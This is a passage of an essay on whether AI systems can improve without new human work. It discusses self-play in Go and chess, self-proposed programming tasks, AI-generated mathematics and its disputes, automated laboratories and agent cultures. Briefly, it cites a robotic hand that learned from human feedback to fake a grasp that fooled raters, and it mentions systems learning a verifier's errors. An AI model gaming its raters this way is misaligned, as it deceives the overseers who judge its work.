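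The best reply to this argument is that in much of medicine, law and scholarship, nobody can yet verify answers without experts. A doctor may have to judge a diagnosis from incomplete records, years before the patient's outcome shows whether it was right, if it ever does. A historian's reading of a treaty may never be conclusively tested. Without these experts, developers today would have no equally good way to tell sound answers from ones that only sound plausible, which helps explain why the companies that supply experts are growing.

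This reply is convincing about current systems but weaker as a case for permanent dependence. Doctors acquire much of their judgement by seeing many patients and learning how they fared, and a machine with enough records and measurements might do the same. Experts can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If raters can't see the difference, further ratings will reward the false grasp, while a sensor in the hand would detect it. Law is harder to hand over to machines because courts partly decide what a contract means in practice, and as long as the judges are human, only they can settle it.

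## Learning without human examples

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person or earlier program without studying any human games. It learned by self-play, in which a program competes against copies of itself or sets tasks for them. Self-play programs are the best counterexamples to the idea that capability has to come from human examples, but most of them play games.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

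DeepMind's earlier Go programs first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved by playing against themselves. One of them defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a later program that started from random weights and trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that one reason for this approach was that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

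The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any board position, the network gives each possible move a probability p and estimates the outcome v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. At every point it follows the move with the highest value of Q + cp√N / (1 + n), where Q is how well the move has turned out so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have worked, or that the network likes and the search has neglected.
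2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. **Retraining.** The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where π is the share of tries that each move received in the search. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.)

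Suppose the network gives an opening move a probability of only 10%, but the search keeps finding that the move leads to good positions and spends half its tries on it. Retraining then moves the network's probability for that move towards 50%. The new network immediately suggests what the previous one found only by searching, and the next search starts from there. The final score of each game is a check on this process, because a search that misjudges positions loses games.

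Search greatly improves play even after training. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

### Results against versions trained on human games

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. That program had an older design, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human games. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training.

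A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games, by 89 games to 11. The match shows that a program could reach this level without human games. It can't prove that the human games did harm, because Master also relied on some hand-designed features.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which played matches of 100 games each.

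| Game | Training games | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. It also found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional Go and later came to prefer new variants. Evidently, a machine with enough practice can work out from the rules much of what human players learned over generations.

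Each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so only the training method carries over between games.

### What people supplied

The researchers gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead, recognise the end of a game and score the result. They also designed the learning method, arranged the network's inputs to fit the board, set a maximum game length and adjusted the amount of random exploration to each game. For AlphaGo Zero, they had to choose among versions of the rules, because the usual ways of scoring Go are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled their borders.

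AlphaZero would have learned the same chess if people had stopped producing anything new on the day its training began. An AI system cut off from people therefore doesn't have to stagnate at chess. But a chess program has a perfect simulator of the game and a result that nobody disputes, and few other activities offer either.

### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that future AI agents could learn most things from the results of their own actions, over months or years. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They acknowledge that earlier self-play programs never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

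Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on changing where rewards come from. In ordinary human feedback, an expert might read a cake recipe and judge whether it sounds good. An agent that has to please the expert cannot discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. They call this a grounded reward because it measures the result of the agent's action.

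Grounded rewards can still depend on people, however. Somebody has to buy the product, take the exam or taste the cake. Silver and Sutton remark that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience. Similarly, an AI system could stop using human examples and still need living people for information.

Someone or something must also decide which measurements to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that turns a user's goal, such as getting fitter, into a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjusts the combination based on the user's satisfaction. They expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning. A blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how to choose the signals or what to do when two of them conflict. The choice matters because exercise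 lowers a person's resting heart rate, but so do beta blockers, and an agent rewarded for heart rate alone might recommend the pills. Chess doesn't have this problem because winning is itself the goal.

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had chosen Google to supply its computing power. By September 2026 it was valued at $5 billion and was hiring six senior people as "cofounders", according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*,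 although none of them had founded it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. The funding and hiring suggest that people take the idea seriously, but they don't show that it works outside games. Better evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

### A model that sets its own tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming tasks and then solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. In some tasks, the model writes a program and an input, the computer runs the program, and the model has to predict the output by reasoning alone. In others, it has to work out the input or reconstruct the program. The system runs the code in Python to check that the tasks are valid and the answers correct.

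The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing good ones. If it solves a proposed task in a share r of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is

1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 otherwise

With eight attempts, a task that the model solves once is worth 0.875 and one that it solves seven times is worth 0.125. Tasks that it always or never solves are worth nothing, so the model has to keep finding harder ones as it improves. The formula gives the highest value to tasks that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

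Training on these tasks raised the average mathematics score of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, even though all the tasks were about programs. Across mathematics and programming, the method beat the best comparable models, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected, by an average of 1.8 points.

The "zero" in the title refers only to the stage after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, which clearly affected the results. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in programming began 3.6 points behind its ordinary counterpart in mathematics and ended 0.7 points ahead. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because even random legal moves eventually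 produce a winner. A language model with random weights would hardly ever write a working program, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is like a game because a proof checker can verify whether an attempt succeeded, but it is much richer than any game. This makes it the best current test of learning without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, according to Silver and Sutton, then generated another 100 million using a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the school students' competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad.

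On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that most results came from a fixed procedure, which on average used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

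About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written math papers had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers have to check the rest themselves. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those are a small share of the 722 papers, but one day is too short to estimate how many errors remain. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but had not endorsed the results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

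Some outside readers had trouble understanding the proofs well enough to check them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and thought it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A badly written proof can still be correct, and a computer can check a Lean proof that no person can follow. But mathematicians can't easily use an argument's ideas elsewhere if they don't understand it.

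The model drew on people's work. People had posed the problems, defined the objects in them, and over decades tried approaches and recorded which ones failed. They also designed Lean and wrote much of its shared library of definitions and theorems. Even a complete Lean proof doesn't show that the result is new or worth caring about.

Judging whether an AI system's result is new depends on human records. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website with the list, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know a solution. GPT-5 had found answers in published papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder reports in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, but it was a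 literature search rather than new mathematics.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age. If the mathematicians are right, the result depended on current human research as well as on old libraries.

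### The objection from inherited rules and problems

These examples suggest a general objection to the idea that AI can learn without people. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, but chess is a product of cumulative culture. Players changed its rules over centuries, and the queen gained its modern moves only in the fifteenth century. Most random sets of rules would make a dull or unplayable game. AlphaZero therefore benefited from a long human search for a game worth playing, which is why Hassabis asks whether such a system could have invented Go.

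The same goes for the other cases. Zhao and colleagues' model used a programming language that people had designed, and it had learned that language from human code. An agent that improves someone's fitness works towards an idea of health that it got from people. Mathematicians chose to study the zeta function out of countless functions they could have defined. On this view, self-play removes human examples but leaves human culture in the rules, the rewards, the language and the choice of problems.

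Systems that learn without human examples still depend on human work, but mostly on work that already exists. A system can be given the rules of chess, a copy of Python and a mathematical library once and keep them permanently. This dependence is a good reason to reject the claim that a machine has built up its knowledge from nothing, but a poor reason to think that machines will always need new human output.

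An AI system would find it harder to rely indefinitely on problems people have already written, because solving them uses them up. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI extended its mathematical tests after its model reached the top of the existing ones. A system that kept improving would eventually answer all the interesting questions in its archive that it could. People could then supply new ones, or the system would have to find its own.

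### Posing new problems and judging them

Whether a machine can pose worthwhile problems depends on what the problems are for. There is already some evidence that it can pose problems useful for its own training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, tasks that a model set for itself were at least as useful as tens of thousands of tasks that people had chosen. However, those models were small, and the tests used to evaluate them came from people.

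The reward in that experiment does not measure whether solving one task is useful for solving others. A program that shuffles forty numbers by an arbitrary rule is hard to follow, so proposing it could earn a high reward. Solving such tasks may teach a model to keep track of details, but the answers have no further use. Mathematicians, by contrast, want problems whose solutions help with other problems.

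A computer could measure that kind of usefulness to some extent. Suppose a new theorem takes 200 lines to prove and shortens 50 existing proofs by 30 lines each. It removes 1,500 lines and adds 200, for a net saving of 1,300. An entry in Popper's endless tables of logarithms would save almost nothing. With a measure like this, a system could propose definitions and conjectures, prove what it can, and keep whatever makes the rest of mathematics simpler, without consulting people.

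Deciding which proofs to count is difficult. If the system counts its own theorems, it can make a useless result look valuable by proving fifty equally useless ones that rely on it. Its standards could then drift, like those of the AI judge that Li and colleagues trained on its own past verdicts. Counting only proofs in the old human archive would prevent this, but would favour questions close to those people had already asked. Early work on curved geometry, which Einstein needed decades later, might have scored badly by that measure.

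Theorems could be judged more independently, without human taste, by their usefulness outside mathematics. A theorem that improves a weather forecast or a chip design is valuable regardless of who posed the question. But the system would need forecasts to make or chips to design, and the value of much pure mathematics would take a long time to appear.

OpenAI's manuscripts provide little evidence either way, because people at the company chose the model's problems and judged which results were significant enough to publish. A better test would let one system choose its own problems for a few years while an equally capable one worked through a list maintained by mathematicians. Researchers could then compare how well each did on practical problems that neither had seen.

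## Automated laboratories and robots as a source of new data

A system that has learned all it can from its archive could still learn by running experiments. In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine the next choice. Such a laboratory might replace part of what people now supply. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that nature is honest. Experimental results can be noisy or confusing, but they are not attempts to deceive. A model can learn to fool a human rater or an AI judge with a plausible answer, but plausibility has no effect on a physical measurement such as a thermometer reading.

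### Around the loop

Each turn of the loop has six steps, and people still take part in all of them:

1. The software forms a hypothesis, for example that a certain salt will raise the yield of a reaction. People choose the goal and decide how to measure success.
2. The software chooses an experiment. People decide which materials and actions it may use, and approve anything that could be dangerous.
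3. Machines carry out the experiment. People buy, prepare and load the supplies, write the machines' basic instructions and repair breakdowns.
4. Instruments measure the result. People calibrate them and prepare reference samples.
5. The software interprets the measurements and revises its predictions. People look into strange results, because a failed experiment can look like a failed theory.
6. The software chooses the next experiment. People decide when to stop, change the goal or buy new equipment.

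Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments. Suppose the goal is to find the recipe that produces the most protein. Before any tests, the software predicts that a typical recipe will yield 2 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 1. The first recipe tested yields 3. The software assumes that similar recipes have similar yields. If ρ is the correlation between the yields of the tested recipe and an untested one, it predicts 2 + ρ(3 − 2) for the untested recipe, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

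It then calculates the expected improvement, which is the average of max(0, y − 3) over all the yields y that the untested recipe might have. Yields below 3 count as zero because the laboratory can always go back to the first recipe. With bell-shaped uncertainty and exact measurements, three candidates compare as follows:

| Untested recipe | ρ | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
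|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of the first | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Moderately different | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The software tests the moderately different recipe, although it predicts a lower yield than it has already obtained. If the result is 3.4 grams, the software moves its search to similar recipes. If the result is 1.5 grams, it lowers its predictions for similar recipes and will probably try a near copy of the first recipe next.

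### From Adam to A-Lab

King led the team that built Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied what genes do in yeast and whose main results appeared in 2009. He describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Adam stored background biology and competing hypotheses as logical statements, gave each hypothesis a probability, and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. With eight equally likely explanations, three well-chosen yes-or-no experiments can find the right one, while testing them one at a time could take seven. A system confined to an archive can't run new experiments and has only the observations people have already made.

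Adam's successor, Eve, screened compounds in the early stages of drug discovery. Eve looked for good results more than explanations, and King considers it the ancestor of most later automated laboratories. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, which used language models to search the web and equipment manuals, write code, and design and carry out chemistry tasks on automated equipment.

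A-Lab, also from 2023, used robots to make inorganic materials. It took its targets from computed predictions, drew on the literature for recipes, and used its own results to choose what to try next. Other chemists disputed that its products were new, arguing in a published critique that the software had misread X-ray patterns and that many products were probably known compounds. An ordered crystal and a disordered one made of the same elements can give similar patterns, so an automated lab can make a powder correctly and still misidentify it. Even a correct identification would not have shown whether the material was new, and the same problem arose with GPT-5's answers to the Erdős problems.

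King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, people set the question and the range of experiments, and the system runs the whole research loop within those limits. At level 5, the system finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods without human intervention. King writes that no existing system matches the breadth or open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. He adds that people still choose most systems' instruments, materials and goals in advance.

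### GPT-5 and a cheaper protein recipe

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, one of the best-documented recent closed loops. GPT-5's task was to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The method combines a DNA template with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and many salts, sugars and other reagents. An instrument can measure the yield by how brightly the protein glows.

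GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate testing up to 78 mixtures four times over. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, measured the glow and returned the results. There were six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had only what it had learned in training |
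| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, web access, analysis software and a recent paper on the same problem |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little apart from the new results |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by a rubric that experts had written |

Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 mixtures on these 480 plates, although the counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the figures for the whole project, 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

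The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025. The cost fell because the yield was 27% higher and the mixture cost about 23% less per litre. Lysate and DNA had made up over 90% of the old cost, so most of the saving per litre must have come from using less of them. The new recipe contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and about 42% less DNA. But Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. It found other ingredients that kept the yield high, and also made those ingredients cheaper.

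People did much more than load the machines. Ginkgo staff wrote all the robots' protocols. When results for the same mixture varied too much in the first round, the staff changed the concentrations of several stock solutions and made one of them more alkaline to keep it from forming solids. They later improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA template. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received these materials, web access, better software and the paper by Olsen and colleagues together. The results don't show how much each one helped. Finding out would require more runs on the same robots, for example with GPT-5 working without the paper, or with Bayesian optimisation choosing the mixtures.

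The paper matters here mainly because it was a new human discovery, published less than a week before OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 suggested several of the paper's important ingredients, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, before the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that the loop was already moving in the same direction and would have got there without the paper, but later, though how much later is unclear.

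The loop also optimised reactions in the robots' small wells, whereas the headline figure of $422 comes from 2-millilitre tubes that staff tested by hand. The recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture there. The price would have been much higher if it had been based on the wells alone.

GPT-5 was better at finding recipes than at explaining them. It noted that in the last round, mixtures with the compound spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without, and proposed that spermidine stabilises DNA and RNA. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures contained spermidine, so other differences between the mixtures may explain the higher yield. The cheapest recipe contained no spermidine. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further testing.

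Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors, partly because the researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed and discarded those that the checking program rejected. The recipes may not transfer well. When the team used one to make twelve other proteins, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the main result covers one protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

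Loading a plate is physical labour, so it counts as material dependence. The project also depended on people for information, both the practical knowledge of how to keep a stock solution from forming solids and the discovery reported in the paper by Olsen and colleagues. GPT-5 learned things from the glow measurements that no person knew. After the first round, it could have continued for some time with only its own results and somebody to refill the machines.

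### Who found the enzyme?

Credit is harder to divide for a discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents picked out 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20.

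One agent found a row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does or whether it can edit genes.

People had already found part of the enzyme system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic credits earlier studies with identifying the enzyme and claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein. The genome of one virus that contains the system had been public since 2021, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). The paper that presented the genome identified the enzyme but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene.

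Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He suggests that information about it may have reached the model in training, but thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic's description implies.

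In an experiment from Anthropic's study that bears on the first possibility, the company asked seven of its models to describe the system from its DNA, according to Infobae. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model detected them in only 32% of attempts. In 39% of the attempts with files, the model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

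A model that was only recalling Mestre's drafts should have depended less on seeing the DNA. The result therefore suggests that the models found the repeats by reading the sequence, although seeing it could also have triggered a memory. A search of the training data for Mestre's work would be stronger evidence. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't compare the two findings in detail while Mestre's research remains unpublished.

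On the second possibility, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the study's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Choosing this family of enzymes was also an expert decision, since people have turned several related enzymes into useful tools. But Anthropic's researchers say the agents chose which candidates to pursue, and noticing an unexpected pattern in one of them is more than following instructions. The fairest description may be that people chose the enzyme family and Claude noticed something in it that published work had missed.

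Even if Mestre's work had no influence, the agents found the pattern in DNA that other people had collected and sequenced. New measurements came only afterwards, and Anthropic's human scientists carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The scientists found that the row of repeats produces separate pieces of RNA during an infection, which indicates that the system is active but not what it does.

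Anthropic used a similar division of labour for protein design in August 2026. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company's models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human input after the first prompt. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, at least one design worked for 14 of the targets. Two of the models had overall success rates above 20%, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90%. If the rate for a target is 20%, ten independent designs have an 89% chance of including at least one that works. If the rate is 0%, more designs of the same kind won't help, and only a laboratory test can show which case applies.

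### When more machines help

Experiments take time, and adding machines shortens a project only up to a point. Suppose that round i of a project has pᵢ plates, one experiment lasts L, and the laboratory has room to run K plates at once. If each round has to wait for the results of the previous one, the experiments take

L × Σ ⌈pᵢ / K⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The table applies this to the six rounds of the protein project. For comparison, it also shows two slower kinds of experiment with the same number of tests in each round.

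| Tests at once | 20-hour protein reaction | 90-day crop trial | Two-year patient follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 days | 118 years | 960 years |
| 10 | 43 days | 13 years | 102 years |
| 50 | 10 days | 3 years | 24 years |
| 146 | 5 days | 1.5 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 | 5 days | 1.5 years | 12 years |

The largest round had 146 plates, so once there is incubator space for that many, each round takes as long as a single experiment and more space saves no time. The real project took six months, although its reactions would have needed only five days with enough incubators. The rest of the time presumably went into preparing and improving materials, analysing results and waiting for equipment, so faster machines or better planning could still have saved a great deal of it. They could save very little of the 12 years in the patient study.

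Running every experiment in one large round would remove the waiting between rounds, but also the chance to learn from earlier results. Twenty ingredients at three concentrations each make about 3.5 billion possible mixtures, too many to test in one round. A system that chooses better experiments can speed up the work more because it needs fewer rounds. If it needs three rounds instead of six, the patient study takes six years.

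A shorter measurement can also replace a longer one. If a blood test after two weeks predicts how patients will do after two years, six rounds take 12 weeks. But the blood test is then the verifier, and the usual risk is that the system learns the test's errors. The protein project had a mild version of this problem when the yield in small wells differed from the yield in tubes.

When experiments are slow, studies that people have already started also become more valuable. A study that has followed the same people since the 1990s has a head start of about thirty years, which adding machines can't shorten. An AI system with its own laboratories might soon stop needing human results on quick chemical reactions, but still need for decades those from long-running studies of ageing or forests.

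### Unfamiliar physical work

The protein project suited robots because every experiment consisted of the same few operations on the same kind of plate. Much laboratory work is less regular, and someone may have to dissect a small animal, free a blocked tube or build a new kind of instrument. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that biology needs robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost instinctively. From what he has seen, robots are not close to doing them. Existing closed-loop laboratories therefore provide little evidence of how an AI system would cope with experiments that nobody has prepared for it.

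GPT-5 ran into this limit when it suggested enzymes that might have reduced costs further. Ginkgo left most of them out because it couldn't buy them. A skilled biochemist might have tried to make one, but the automated system could only combine materials that people had stocked.

Robots can also collect data outside laboratories by attempting physical tasks. When a robot tries to pick up a cup, its cameras and joint sensors record what it did, and another sensor can register whether the cup stayed in its grip, without anyone describing the event. Adding machines speeds up this kind of collection much more than it speeds up a study with sequential rounds, because the attempts don't have to wait for one another. A thousand robots making 60 attempts each per hour produce 60,000 attempts an hour, and developers can train one model on all of them and copy it back to every robot.

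Someone or something still has to put the cup back, replace broken cups and choose the next task. Simulated robots avoid the breakages but learn the simulator's errors. A robot also has to be able to attempt a task before it can learn much from failing, so it collects the least useful data on the most unfamiliar tasks.

People usually overcome the same difficulty by watching someone skilled, as apprentice arrow-makers did in Tierra del Fuego. Automated laboratories might gradually record more of this practical knowledge, because they can log every volume, temperature and failed attempt. But until robots can do the irregular work, those logs will leave out the part of the skill that people still perform by hand.

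## Whether AI agents can build up a culture of their own

Robots that share one model can pool what they learn, but a cumulative culture also needs later learners to improve on what they inherit. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that individuals acquire from one another and that can affect their behaviour. This definition doesn't require the individuals to be human, so what one AI agent learns from another can count as culture.

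The paper "Machine Culture" defines its title term as any culture that machines mediate or generate, and looks for effects on variation, transmission and selection. Its best example of variation is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but they became much better after the match. Some of the players' new moves came neither from older human practice nor from AlphaGo. Chatbots affect transmission by teaching people what the chatbots learned from text. Recommendation programs affect selection by influencing which songs or posts people come across, and people also choose which models to use.

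People take part in all these examples, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect culture to remain a mixture of human and machine work. They suggest the human part may be crucial for preserving variety, but they also think machines could probably find ways to preserve it without people.

### A test for accumulation

AI agents would have a cumulative culture of their own if later agents did better than earlier ones because of what the earlier ones passed on, without new human input. Establishing the cause is hard, since later agents might do better only because they have had more practice. Researchers therefore need to compare them with agents that inherit nothing.

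Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, use a demanding version of this comparison. If there are G generations and each agent gets T steps of experience, they require that

score of generation G after T steps > score of a single learner after G × T steps

With five generations of a million steps each, the last agent has to beat one that practised alone for five million steps.

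The experiments used three small tasks. In one, an agent guesses the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it moves around a 7 × 7 grid and has to discover the order in which to visit several goals, although it sees only the nine squares in front of it. In the third, it tries to find a short route through cities whose positions are partly hidden. Each new agent practises alongside the best agent of the previous generation but gets no direct reward for copying it. The chance of seeing that predecessor falls steadily from 100% to zero, so the new agent eventually has to manage alone.

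In one version of the experiment, the weights stayed fixed and agents learned only through their short-term memory. In the other, each generation trained from random weights. Agents learning across generations beat the single agent learning alone in both versions. With retraining, agents on the digit task needed only one round of inheritance to beat an agent that had trained alone for five generations' worth of steps, while agents on the route task improved much less after the first two generations.

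Part of this advantage may come from starting afresh, because agents that train for a long time tend to settle into early habits. Resetting part of a lone agent's network also helped. But agents with both a predecessor and a reset did better than agents with only one, so inheritance seems to have helped separately from the reset.

Agents in the short-term-memory version first had to learn how to learn from others, so they practised beside a demonstrator that had the answers but made deliberate errors. When the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on it too much and later generations improved less. With a suitable error rate, later generations surpassed the demonstrators on the digit task.

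These agents pass the test, although people designed the tasks, the rewards and the rule for choosing the best agent. But the tasks are narrow, so this ratchet, like the homing pigeons', is not open-ended.

### Transmission without improvement

Groups of language-model agents can develop shared habits that nobody prescribed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) had 24 copies of the same model play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gained 100 points if its partner picked the same one and lost 50 otherwise. Agents had a record of their last five games, but the prompt did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 took about as long.

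The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. When the only choices were Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game. By the third game this had risen to 56.3%, because agents that had failed with both letters did not treat them alike. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time at the start of the game would not have revealed this bias.

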